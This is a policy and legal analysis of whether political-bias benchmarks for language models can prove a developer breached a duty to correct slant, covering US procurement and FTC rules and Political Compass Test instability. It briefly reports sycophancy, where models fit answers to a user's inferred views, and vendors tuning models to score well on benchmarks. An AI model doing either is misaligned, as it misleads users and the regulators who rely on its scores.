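# Whether political-bias benchmarks can establish breach of a duty to correct AI slant

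## The duty, the tests and the argument that joins them

Political slant in a language model is a systematic lean in its outputs toward one political side, whatever the cause. Researchers who test chatbots have mostly reported a lean to the left, and governments have begun to write rules about slant. In the United States, for example, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office (OMB), covers the models that federal agencies buy. Some existing or proposed rules would hold developers responsible for unintended slant. Enforcing such a rule requires evidence, and most of the available evidence is scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a scoring method that researchers use to compare models.

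Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) observe in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* that participants in debates about AI governance often take a measured left lean as evidence that developers built their own preferences into their products. A legal finding needs more steps than this inference, partly because slant has several possible origins.

### Where slant comes from

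A language model is a program that learns to continue text. Its developer first trains it on a vast amount of writing, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which writes fluently but follows instructions poorly. In post-training, the developer turns the base model into a chatbot by training it on sample dialogues and then adjusting it toward answers that people prefer. The adjustment often uses a reward model, a second model trained on human ratings to score answers. Finally, whoever runs the chatbot puts a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before every conversation. The chatbot's reply to a question such as whether the rich pay too much tax depends on the initial training, the post-training and the system prompt.

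Political slant can come from a model's training text. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from the training sets of three openly released model families and sorted them by political leaning. Most had no political leaning. Among those that did, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every set, by a factor of 1.66 to 6.29. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the text also correlated with those of the resulting models, at 0.88 on average. Eight issues is a small sample, and Ceron and colleagues do not claim that changing the text would change the model in proportion. Still, a developer that gathered whatever text was available could end up with a left-leaning model without wanting one.

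Feedback can add slant too, sometimes for unexplained reasons. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained small reward models only on factual material, such as science questions and true and false statements about the world, after removing explicitly political items. The models then scored thousands of matched pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, they gave the left-leaning statements a higher average reward. Stylistic quirks did not explain most of the effect, and Fulay and colleagues left its cause open.

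A developer's product can also inherit values from the model it is built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that reward models trained on the same preference data differed depending on their base model. Those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about fellowship, such as "love", and those built on Meta's Llama favoured words about individual achievement and liberty, such as "freedom". These differences show that values can pass into a product without anyone deciding on them, although the values found here are not positions on a left-right scale.

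Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, trace the slant to post-training instead. They compared the base and post-trained versions of seven models on scenarios about disputes between countries. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. Clear national preferences appeared after post-training, and in six of the seven families the shift ran in the direction one would associate with the developer's home country or region. The study covered only geopolitics and used small models, and Bladon and Bent concede that base models may have leanings their test does not detect. The result therefore does not refute Ceron and colleagues, who found the leftward pattern already present in most base models. It still matters for blame, because developers make many of their choices about a model's behaviour during post-training.

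Some of those choices are clearly deliberate. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes how the company rewards Claude for even-handed traits during training and includes instructions on political balance in the system prompt, which it has found can substantially change the answers. A developer could use the same tools to tilt a model. An outsider who sees only the answers will struggle to tell an inherited slant from an instructed one. This is a large part of the appeal of a no-intent rule, which a developer can break without proof that it meant to produce the slant.

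### What the duty requires

A duty to correct requires a developer to look for slant in its model and reduce it, whether or not anyone intended the slant. A developer breaches the duty by failing to do this, so the existence of slant is not itself a breach. A developer that tests its model and removes as much slant as current methods allow has kept the duty, even if some slant remains. One that never tests has neglected the duty to look for slant, even if its model happens to have none.

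A ban on deliberate bias is narrower than a duty to correct slant. An accuser needs evidence of purpose to enforce it, such as an internal message or a line in the guidelines for raters, and a benchmark score is at most a reason to look for such evidence. Under a duty to disclose, a developer can publish that its model has a political slant and leave the model unchanged, which a duty to correct does not allow.

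A guarantee of neutral output goes much further than any of these, because a single slanted answer would break it, however hard the developer had tried. Probably nobody could keep such a guarantee. For the test described in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI wrote reference answers to illustrate the objectivity it wanted, and even those did not score zero on its own scale of bias. Ceron and colleagues call real political neutrality impossible because giving every opinion equal room would mean including defences of Nazism. A duty to correct avoids this difficulty by requiring effort and improvement, but it raises the harder question of how much effort is enough.

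### What an accuser has to prove

The facts an accuser must prove depend on the legal form of the rule. Under strict liability, the accuser must show that the product had the forbidden property and, where the law requires it, that harm resulted. The developer cannot defend itself by showing that it took care. Strict liability for slant would therefore come close to making developers guarantee neutral output.

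To prove negligence, the accuser has to show that the developer owed a duty of care, that it did less than a reasonable developer would have done in its place, and that this failure caused damage. Proof of slant covers only part of that. The accuser also needs to establish what the developer knew or should have known about the slant, and what it could have done to correct it without an unreasonable burden.

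The FTC (2016), the US consumer-protection regulator, restates that a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they do or decide. Intent is not part of the test. The FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* also covers cases in which a company leaves out information that customers need in order not to be misled. In a deception claim, a benchmark score plays a different part, because the accuser compares the model with the company's own description of it. OpenAI, for example, opens its account by stating that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction", though lawyers could dispute whether that is a promise or an aim.

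A duty to correct resembles negligence more than it resembles the other forms. A legislature could still write one that requires no proof of damage, and it would have a practical reason to, since it is hard to show that a slightly slanted answer harmed any particular person.

### The tests

Researchers measure slant with three families of test.

- **Questionnaires** present political statements and record whether the model agrees. The best known is the Political Compass Test (PCT), which Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, examine in detail: 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", each with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A weighted sum of the answers gives one economic and one social coordinate.
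- **Graded written answers** begin with an open question, and a grader, either a person or another model, then scores the reply for signs of slant. One of the roughly 500 prompts in OpenAI's test reads: "What are the biggest costs of an open US border with Mexico?"
- **Tasks with an outside answer key** give the model a job and compare its output with labels that already exist. In hate-speech detection, one of two such tasks in Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, an item might be a post about a religious group, which the model must mark as hateful or not. Slant would show up as uneven errors, for instance if the model missed more abuse of one group than of another.

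The Political Compass Test (PCT) has no neutral option, so a model that follows the rules has to take a side (a forced choice). In an unforced answer, the model may decline, stay neutral or argue both sides. Most users get unforced answers, which is one reason to be cautious about using a questionnaire score as evidence.

### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable to the extent that it repeats when irrelevant details change. It is valid to the extent that it captures what people use it to show, so the same reading can be valid for one use but not for another. Suppose a man steps on his bathroom scale five mornings in a row and reads 80 kilograms each time, wherever the scale sits on the floor. The scale is reliable, and it may also be a valid measure of his weight. It is a poor measure of his fitness, because a trained rower and an office worker who never exercises can both weigh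 80 kilograms.

Psychologists have long worried about whether their measurements accurately reflect the phenomenon they are meant to measure, because they study things like personality that can't be measured directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies their term for this, construct validity, to benchmarks.

A score on the Political Compass Test can be reliable without measuring a model's politics. Debevc and colleagues ran the questionnaire with the answer options in several different orders and averaged the results. Under that design, a model that picks options at random, or always picks whichever comes first, averages out at the exact centre of the compass. It lands near the centre again when the test is repeated, but this does not prove that its politics are moderate.

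### From a score to a breach

The argument from a benchmark score to a finding of breach has five premises:

1. The score repeats.
2. It reflects what users actually receive.
3. It shows a departure from the standard that the duty sets.
4. The developer could have corrected the slant and failed to.
5. The evidence is certain enough for the consequence that follows.

The argument fails if any premise fails.

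The first premise is about reliability. If a small change in wording changes the score a lot, the accuser and the developer can each choose the wording that suits them, and a tribunal has no principled way to prefer one result.

The second premise moves the argument from the test to ordinary use. Röttger and colleagues note that real users do not typically put survey questions to a chatbot. Users also reach the same model through different products. Anthropic tested Claude with the system prompt from its own chatbot, but businesses that build on Claude can configure it to reflect their own values, so one score cannot describe what all their customers read. Models also tend to fit their answers to what the user seems to believe or want, a tendency called sycophancy. Törnberg and Schimmel think feedback training plausibly strengthens it, since human raters tend to prefer agreement. For reasons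 like these, Röttger and colleagues recommend local claims, limited to one task, wording and group of users, over global claims about what a model believes.

Every test, even one that produces repeatable scores from realistic conversations, measures distance from a reference point, the position or pattern of answers that it treats as free of slant. The third premise holds only if that reference point matches the standard in the rule. On the PCT the reference point is the centre of the compass, and Debevc and colleagues see no reason to assume that this centre corresponds to average opinion in any given country. Anthropic states the wider problem directly: "There is no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

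The fourth premise concerns the developer's conduct, which no score measures. Evidence that a remedy exists would help the accuser. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that Andrew Hall, a political economist there, and two coauthors got many models to take a more neutral stance with a small change to the prompt. If the fix is that simple, a developer that ignored it looks careless. But the accuser would still have to show that the fix works across the product without making other answers worse, and that this developer had neglected it. Under strict liability, the accuser would not need the fourth premise, so the choice between the two legal forms matters a great deal to a developer.

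The certainty required for the fifth premise depends on what is at stake. A score that justifies a letter asking for an explanation may fall well short of justifying a fine. Even when each of the first four premises is likely, the chance that all four are true can be below 50 percent. If a regulator considers each one 80 percent likely and treats them as independent, that chance is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. The premises are probably not independent, so the true figure could well be higher.

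Even if a premise fails, the developer may still have breached the duty. User complaints, the company's own test results or messages between its engineers might prove a breach that no benchmark could.

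## Which rules make slant a legal matter, and which of them require intent

A developer that wants to sell a language model to the US government has to accept contract terms about political slant. The terms stem from Trump's Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which OMB implemented in December 2025 through memo M-26-04. In July 2026 the FTC made a broader proposal to treat some undisclosed steering of chatbots as consumer deception. Neither the contract terms nor the FTC proposal makes entirely clear whether unintended slant counts.

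### The terms for federal purchases

The order tells agency heads to buy only language models built in line with two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". It also forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find them. OMB's memo repeats the neutrality principle almost word for word but omits the order's one example of a dogma, "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

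The rule can be read in two ways because "intentionally" appears in only one of its two sentences. On an output reading, the sentences impose separate obligations, and a model breaks the rule if its answers lean to one side, whatever the cause. On a design reading, the sentence about developers explains the sentence about models, so only deliberately encoding a slant breaks the rule.

On the output reading, an agency would have to show that the model's answers lean in the kind of work the agency bought it for. A benchmark is natural evidence of that if its scores are repeatable and its reference point matches what the contract means by "neutral". A lean absorbed from training text, of the kind Ceron and colleagues describe, would count against the vendor on this reading but, however large, not on the design reading. There, the agency would need evidence of a choice, such as a line in the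 system prompt, an instruction to the people who rate answers or a message between engineers. It would also have to show that users could not readily see the judgment in question.

There are decent arguments for both readings. Lawyers usually presume that drafters vary their words for a reason, and the two sentences have different subjects and verbs. The memo also directs agencies to set up a process for staff to report "outputs that violate" the principles, which makes sense only if an output can be a violation.

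On the other side, "manipulate" normally implies a purpose, and in the order Trump complains about biases "built into AI models". He also instructed OMB to account for technical limitations. The strongest evidence is probably the passage that describes the neutrality principle as a requirement "to be transparent about ideological judgments", since it is hard to see how a vendor could be transparent about a judgment that nobody made. A vendor can meet this requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations.

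The evidence in the order does not settle the matter. Trump cites three incidents, none of them a benchmark result. In one, an image generator changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. He attributes those pictures to training that put DEI ahead of accuracy, so he infers the developer's intent directly from the model's output.

### What a vendor stands to lose

Every solicitation or order for a language model issued since the memo must include terms on the two principles. Agencies should also mark certain requirements as material to eligibility and payment, meaning that a vendor must meet them to hold the contract and be paid. If the vendor refuses to correct an identified failure, the agency can terminate the contract for default. Under the executive order, the vendor first gets a reasonable period to cure the problem, and if the agency then terminates, it charges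 the vendor for taking the model out of service.

This procedure makes the dispute over intent less important. Suppose an agency finds that its chatbot gives fuller answers to requests from one political side, and tells the vendor. The vendor may not have known. But if it then declines to act, the agency has a record of notice and refusal, and does not need to show what the engineers originally intended. This is close to a duty to correct, although it binds only companies that chose to sell to the government.

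On the most natural reading of the memo's appendix, the requirements OMB wants agencies to treat as material are the documentation requirements. A vendor that withholds its bias evaluations might therefore be more clearly in default than one that hands over evaluations showing a political lean.

Every vendor must supply its acceptable-use policy, guidance for users, a channel for complaints and at least one "card", a document that summarizes the model, the system or the data and often includes benchmark scores. An agency that wants more assurance can ask about training, system prompts, content filters and any changes the vendor made to comply with another government's rules. It can also ask for benchmark scores on bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy, and for the results and methods of the vendor's own bias evaluations. OMB's example of such an evaluation is "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented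 topics".

OMB does not name a benchmark, set a passing score, or define what pattern of answers would count as neutral. A score is therefore information that a buyer can use in several ways without alleging a breach. For instance, if the solicitation provides for it, an agency can weigh the disclosures when it compares offers, so a poor score could keep a vendor from winning the contract.

OMB also expects neutrality to matter more for some uses than for others. It says neutrality is less important for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, while a public-facing chatbot may need extra documentation. This fits Röttger and colleagues' advice to make local claims about slant, since an agency can test the specific use it has in mind.

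The memo has limits that matter to any argument for basing a wider duty on it. It does not apply to national security systems, and agencies need not apply it to models they obtain under a free open-source licence. It does not govern how agencies regulate AI outside government. It expires after two years, in December 2027, unless OMB's director decides otherwise. The order creates no privately enforceable right, so a citizen who gets a slanted answer from an agency's chatbot cannot sue under it.

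### Vendors that grade themselves

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, thinks the arrangement asks too little of vendors. Hickok (2026) points out in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that an earlier OMB memo on buying AI requires independent evaluation, whereas M-26-04 does not mention it. The AI industry itself develops many of the common benchmarks. A company also has an obvious interest in a good result, and can tune its model to do well on a popular benchmark while the model still goes wrong in ordinary use.

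She also criticizes the rest of the paperwork. OMB sets no minimum level of detail for the cards, so a vendor can answer in generalities. For example, she notes that the word "bias" does not appear in the card for Grok 4.1, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. User complaints go to the vendor, which decides whether anything needs fixing.

Existing contracts are another gap, because agencies have to amend them only "to the extent practicable". According to Hickok, xAI signed a contract in September 2025 to supply Grok for 18 months. Unless agencies amend it, that contract will run on its original terms for roughly the first fifteen months of the two years the memo is in effect.

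Hickok is arguing for a remedy that her organisation had already proposed, and her evidence against Grok consists of striking individual answers, not systematic tests. The point about conflicts of interest still holds. OMB's memo lists tools for comparing models among the things an agency may ask a vendor about, so an agency could run its own tests, but the memo doesn't require it to. If it doesn't run them, it might have to rely in a dispute over termination on scores the vendor produced using a method the vendor chose.

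### The FTC's proposal

The FTC published its text on 1 July 2026, after a 2-0 vote, and took comments until the end of the month. It was responding to a presidential order of December 2025, which directed it to address state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs of AI models" (FTC, 2026). The legal basis is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business conduct.

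The FTC first argues that AI companies have advertised, both openly and by implication, that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) lists some of the marketing that the FTC relies on, including xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The FTC says customers believe these claims, and cites a figure that they accept outputs without further checking more than 90 percent of the time. It argues that if a company then secretly trains its model to put some other aim ahead of accuracy, customers are not getting what they think they are getting. Its example is a model trained to correct "historical injustices" in the facts.

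Under the FTC's proposed policy, a company could avoid liability by disclosing that its system puts certain objectives ahead of what users ask for. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the disclosure would have to be repeated, clear and conspicuous. A line in the terms of service would not be enough. The proposal therefore amounts to a duty to disclose slant rather than a duty to correct it.

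As in any deception case, the FTC would not need to show an intent to deceive. The company's motive makes no difference either. The FTC mentions profit, a wish to shape public opinion and compliance with state law as possible motives for steering and treats them all alike. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, criticizes much of the proposal but agrees that this part is settled law.

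The FTC's proposal seems to require deliberate steering. It excludes hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because of technical limitations. According to PPC Land, that leaves "a deliberate design choice" to put an undisclosed objective ahead of accuracy. *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, a law-firm analysis on Mondaq, interprets the proposal the same way.

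Suppose a company instructs its chatbot never to cite a certain think tank, because its staff consider the work unreliable, and does not tell users. The company has steered the model deliberately, though it does not intend to deceive anyone. A second company, which trains on whatever text it can find and ends up with a chatbot that leans left, has not steered its model, and the proposal probably does not cover it.

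It is harder to say whether the FTC's text covers a third company, which runs its own bias test, finds a lean and releases the model unchanged. One could call that a design choice, since the company knew what it was selling, but one could equally say that failing to remove a lean is different from putting one in. The FTC's exception for technical limitations does not obviously help the company if a small change to the prompt would have reduced the lean. A duty to correct would easily cover this case.

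### Whether a score could show deliberate steering

A single score could not, since an inherited lean and an instructed one can look the same from outside.

Benchmark scores could help locate the source of a slant. If a chatbot answers neutrally without its system prompt and leans left with it, the lean comes from text that somebody at the company wrote. The same comparison works between a base model and its post-trained version, which is how Bladon and Bent traced national preferences to post-training. Neither comparison proves that anyone wanted the political effect. An instruction meant to stop a chatbot insulting people, for example, might also change its answers on immigration.

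These comparisons also require access that outsiders usually lack, since the public cannot switch off a commercial chatbot's system prompt or query its base model. The FTC, however, can order companies to produce reports under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, and PPC Land notes that it has already used this power on seven chatbot companies over child safety. Sayyed suggests using it again to find out whether the steering that worries the FTC happens. He observes that the FTC supports its central claim, that companies are training models to distort facts, with a single news report about one employee's remarks.

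A benchmark score could help justify such an order, but the documents produced in response would have to prove the steering. Even then, the FTC might struggle to separate steering from normal development. In a joint filing, *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), the digital-rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF stress that post-training always involves choices that reflect human values, so there is no unaltered model to compare with. PPC Land likewise finds no clear boundary in the text between routine safety training and prohibited steering.

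Benchmark scores are more useful where a company has expressly promised neutrality, because the FTC can then test the model against the promise and does not have to prove deliberate steering. They could also help the developer, which is legally required to have a reasonable basis for such a claim and could establish one through careful testing before making it.

### The objections to the proposal

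In a comment published by the think tank TechFreedom, Sayyed raises several objections about evidence. The FTC's own 1983 policy on deception requires outside evidence of how consumers understand an implied claim whenever the meaning is not plain from the advertisement, so the agency would need surveys, advertising tests or consumer testimony for each company. He regards much of the marketing language that the FTC quotes as puffery, meaning vague boasts that the law assumes nobody takes literally. The 90 percent figure is evidence that people rely on chatbots, but not of what they believe about how developers train them.

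If he is right, even perfect proof of slant would not be enough for the FTC, because benchmarks measure models and the FTC would still need evidence about customers. He also says the FTC usually holds back when a product is cheap, frequently used and easy to evaluate, because the market tends to punish deception. He thinks many chatbots fit that description, partly because outsiders publicly benchmark them almost as soon as they appear. The existence of benchmarks could therefore be a reason for the FTC not to act against a company.

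He also doubts that "accuracy" means anything for much of what chatbots do. A factual question has an accurate answer, but a contested historical question may have many defensible ones. He would confine the policy to what an investigator can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it claimed to. Most questionnaire items would then be useless to the FTC. The proposition "the freer the market, the freer the people" has no accurate response, so a model that agrees with it has not suppressed accuracy.

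The three digital-rights groups make the broadest constitutional case. They start from *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 decision in which the US Supreme Court held that social media platforms engage in protected expression when they choose which posts to display and how. The groups argue that developers make comparable choices when they choose a model's training data and objectives. The FTC must examine an output's content to judge its accuracy, so in their view the rule regulates speech by its content. They conclude that the rule also disfavours one side of a political debate, because the FTC's examples of bad objectives include "equity" and the correction of historical injustices.

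They ask readers to imagine the same policy applied to newspapers. An agency would announce that papers have promised to report the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or carry a permanent disclaimer. They warn that a later Commission could use the same power over how a model treats climate science or vaccines.

The FTC's best reply is that companies could still build whatever they like, as long as they described it honestly. That reply is strong for express promises, and the groups themselves accept that the FTC keeps its authority over marketing claims. It is weaker when the FTC infers the promise from a slogan and then decides how prominent the correction must be. Sayyed thinks a requirement to make a purely factual disclosure would survive a constitutional challenge, but a rule that made companies adopt the government's description of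 their choices as "ideology" would not.

He also finds the FTC's exemptions hard to justify. The FTC exempts limits that companies impose for cybersecurity, for example, although an undisclosed security limit can frustrate a user just as an undisclosed political aim can. He would have the FTC apply the same test to every undisclosed objective.

It is still unsettled how far the Constitution protects a chatbot's answers. The Supreme Court did not decide the question in *Moody*, and Sayyed notes that some of the justices have said so. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, considers some uses of AI models protected speech, but not others.

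The free-speech objection to federal purchasing rules is weaker. Even the three groups concede that Executive Order 14319 "may well be permissible" for models that the government buys, since the government can generally choose which speech to adopt as its own. In the United States, a company can probably lose a federal contract over an unintended slant more easily than it can be penalized for one. A general duty to correct slant would also face a stronger free-speech objection than the FTC's proposal does, because companies could not choose to disclose the slant and keep it.

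The proposal does not seem to have been finalized by the end of September 2026. The official notice, the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), is labeled "Proposed policy statement" and has no effective date. The lawyer Anthony DiResta still calls it a "Proposed Statement" in *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, a podcast transcript that was online in late September. Even if finalized, the statement would not be a binding regulation, only an explanation of how the FTC intends to apply an existing law.

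### Action by the states

The state law that most concerns the FTC is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers discrimination rather than politics. As the FTC describes it, the act made AI companies liable for discriminatory outcomes when customers used their products. Liability for outcomes does not depend on intent, and the FTC fears that companies would quietly distort accurate answers to comply.

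Colorado has since replaced the law. The new version takes effect in January 2027, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, explains that it uses existing civil rights laws as the standard for bias. It offers little to someone complaining of political slant, but it shows that American legislators have been willing to regulate what AI systems do regardless of what their makers intended. Sayyed sees no conflict with federal law, because a company could adjust its model as Colorado requires and tell its customers that it had done so.

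In Missouri, official action began with a very informal test. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then the state's attorney general, sent letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about their chatbots' responses to a single request to rank the last five US presidents on antisemitism. Some chatbots had put Donald Trump last. Bailey demanded information on whether the companies had trained their products to give biased answers while advertising them as neutral.

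This is a very weak measurement. It uses one question in one wording, it pushes the model to produce a ranking, and there is no agreed correct order to compare the answers with. But Bailey was asking for information and had not found a violation, and officials often open inquiries on thin evidence. His letters also asked how the companies had trained their models and what they had told their customers, neither of which the chatbots' answers could show.

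| Regime | Must the accuser show intent? | Role of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Order 14319 and M-26-04, output reading | No | Vendors' bias evaluations and benchmark scores serve as documentation, with no pass mark |
| Order 14319 and M-26-04, design reading | Yes, intentional encoding of partisan judgments | The same documentation, but a score does not show intent |
| FTC proposal of July 2026 | Not intent to deceive, but apparently deliberate steering | None specified; a score could help justify a demand for documents |
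| Ordinary deception law, where a company has promised neutrality | No | A score could help show that the promise was false, or that the company had a basis for it |
| Missouri inquiry of 2025 | Not decided; the letters asked about training and advertising | Answers to a single question prompted the letters |

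## Whether questionnaire scores survive a change of wording or format

The first premise requires a score to stay the same when a tester changes something unrelated to politics, such as a verb in the question or the order of the answers. Much of the research on this uses the Political Compass Test (PCT), and some of the instability researchers have found comes from how the PCT is scored.

### How the PCT turns answers into coordinates

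Each of the 62 propositions has four possible answers, none of them neutral, and each answer is worth a set number of points. The points add up to an economic and a social coordinate, each from −10 to +10. Negative numbers mean left on the economic axis and libertarian on the social axis.

The test's publisher does not disclose the weights. Debevc and colleagues inferred them by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the public website and finding weights that reproduced the coordinates it returned. They fitted the weights on 322 sets and checked them on the other 50, where the typical error was about 0.003 points. According to this reconstruction, 18 propositions affect the economic coordinate and 43 affect the social one. The remaining proposition, about stopping "predator multinationals" from creating monopolies, affects neither.

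The PCT is most sensitive to changed answers on its economic axis, the one people usually mean by left and right, because it has so few economic propositions. Switching an economic answer from one extreme to the other moves the economic coordinate by 1.11 points on average, compared with 0.47 points on the social coordinate for a social answer. A model that reverses three strong economic answers in the same direction therefore moves by more than three points on average.

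### What happened when researchers changed the prompt

Röttger and colleagues first reviewed earlier research and found 12 studies, published by February 2024, that had given the PCT to a language model. Ten of them used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers. Only three checked robustness in any way beyond repeating the same prompt. In one of those three, negating the propositions moved GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, much closer to the centre, though it stayed on the libertarian left.

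Röttger and colleagues then ran their own experiments on up to ten models. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to zero, so any change in the answers should come from the prompt.

Röttger and colleagues first listed the four options without telling the model that it had to choose one. Four of the ten models never gave a valid answer, and a fifth model gave only one across the 62 propositions. Even the most compliant model failed to choose about a quarter of the time. The researchers read 100 of the invalid answers and found that 63 gave arguments for both sides and only 6 were outright refusals. Most of these answers addressed the proposition, but in a form that the PCT cannot score. The researchers conclude that if a model takes a side only under pressure, it is hard to justify inferring anything about the model from the side it takes.

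They also varied how forcefully the prompt demanded a valid answer. The mildest of four prompts told the model to answer only with the label, and the strongest warned that otherwise the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. The two GPT-4 models almost never complied with any of them. The GPT-3.5 models gave valid answers at least 80.6 percent of the time. The Llama 2 models followed plain instructions but stopped complying once the prompt included threats. A tester who needs 62 valid answers may have to use different prompts for different models, and the difference between two models' scores could then come partly from the prompts.

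Röttger and colleagues tested the effect of wording on the two models that gave the most valid answers, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. They wrote ten versions of the opening question, such as "What is your view on the following proposition" instead of "What is your opinion". Both models stayed on the libertarian left, but their positions moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the Political Compass Test's chart for the 2020 election. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions. For example, it agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view".

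In their last experiment, Röttger and colleagues replaced the four options with a writing task, such as a blog post giving an opinion on the proposition. GPT-4 labelled each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and its labels matched human readers' almost perfectly. On about one proposition in three (19 for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral 7B), the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in writing. No proposition showed the reverse. This suggests that the multiple-choice format itself encouraged agreement, though the researchers did not test this explanation.

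The changed answers were mostly more right-wing on economic questions and more libertarian on social ones. However, the writing prompts also told the models to take a clear stance, so this experiment compares two kinds of forced answer and does not show what the models would have written if free to stay neutral.

### How rewording can change a verdict

To illustrate, suppose a regulator presumes that a model is too slanted if its economic coordinate is below −3. No existing rule sets such a limit.

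When Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 how it "perceives" the propositions, it scored (−1.5, −1.9), with the economic coordinate first. When they asked it to "state" its opinion, it scored (−3.2, −4.4), so whether the model passes depends on which wording is used.

The regulator could specify the questionnaire's wording in the rule. This would settle which test to run, but the rule's drafters would in effect decide the verdict by choosing the wording. Averaging over many wordings would be better, provided that the regulator chose them before seeing any scores.

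Instability across wordings matters most for models that score near the limit. Mistral 7B scored −3.6 on the economic axis when asked for its "perspective" and −6.0 when asked how it "perceives" the propositions, so it fails under both wordings. If the limit were −5 instead, it would pass under the first wording and fail under the second, while GPT-3.5 would pass easily.

### Newer models

Röttger and colleagues ran their experiments on these older models in January 2024 and thought that later models, with more thorough training, might give steadier answers.

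In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) questioned nine models, including GPT-5, about 24 political issues, most of them international disputes such as the war in Ukraine. The questions took five forms: direct, with a counterargument, with arguments for both sides, with reversed framing, and in the language of a country involved. Models kept the same stance in 118 of 216 cases, or about 55 percent.

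That is a harsh standard, because a counterargument, unlike a synonym, is a reason to change an answer. When Alali and colleagues only paraphrased the direct questions, with three versions of each, GPT-5 gave conflicting answers on one of 24 issues and Mistral 7B on 11. The newer model was clearly more consistent, although three wordings are not many and few of these issues divide left from right.

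In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested four small open models using the ten wordings from Röttger and colleagues. The wording strongly affected economic scores on the Political Compass Test and affected social scores less consistently. On the 8 Values questionnaire, it affected every score of every model. Settings such as temperature made almost no difference.

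Kamal and colleagues also fine-tuned the models (trained them a little further) on eight collections of text, four political and four neutral. The scores often shifted significantly, and the neutral text shifted them about as often as the political text did. A score may therefore apply only to the exact version tested. If a business fine-tunes a model to summarise scientific papers, the model's PCT score could change even though the training had nothing to do with politics.

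### Where the variation comes from

Debevc and colleagues (September 2026) tried to measure how much each detail of the test matters, using four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and four of Alibaba's Qwen 3. They varied the language, introductory text, instruction, answer labels and order of the options, among other things. There were far too many combinations to run them all, so they drew 300 for each condition, using a method that spreads the draws evenly. Each of the 14 languages, for example, came up about 21 times.

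They did not wait for the model to pick an answer. They read off the probability that it gave to each of the four options and calculated the coordinate it would score on average. They then split the variation in the scores as follows:

Var(C) = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s])

Here C is the coordinate on one axis and s is a configuration, meaning one complete combination of language, instruction, labels and so on.

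The left-hand side is the total variance of the score. The first term on the right, which Debevc and colleagues call response entropy, is the variation that remains when the prompt stays the same. A model might answer "agree" with a probability of 60 percent and "disagree" with 40 percent, so its answer would vary from run to run. The formula averages this variance over all configurations.

The second term is prompt sensitivity. It takes the model's average score under each configuration and measures how far those averages differ from one another. Debevc and colleagues split it further:

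Var(E[C | s]) ≈ σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ_K² + σ_res²

Each numbered term is the variance due to one of the K controlled factors, such as language. The last term is the residual, the variance that no single factor explains, including effects that two factors have only in combination. The equation is approximate because the sampling method leaves slight correlations between the factors.

Suppose a test uses two wordings equally often. The model averages −2 under one and −4 under the other, with a variance of 1 under each. Response entropy, the variance within each wording, is therefore 1. Prompt sensitivity, the variance between the two averages, is also 1, because each is one point from the overall average of −3. The total variance is 2. A tester who used only the first wording would measure a variance of 1 and report an average of −2, with no sign that the average depends on the wording.

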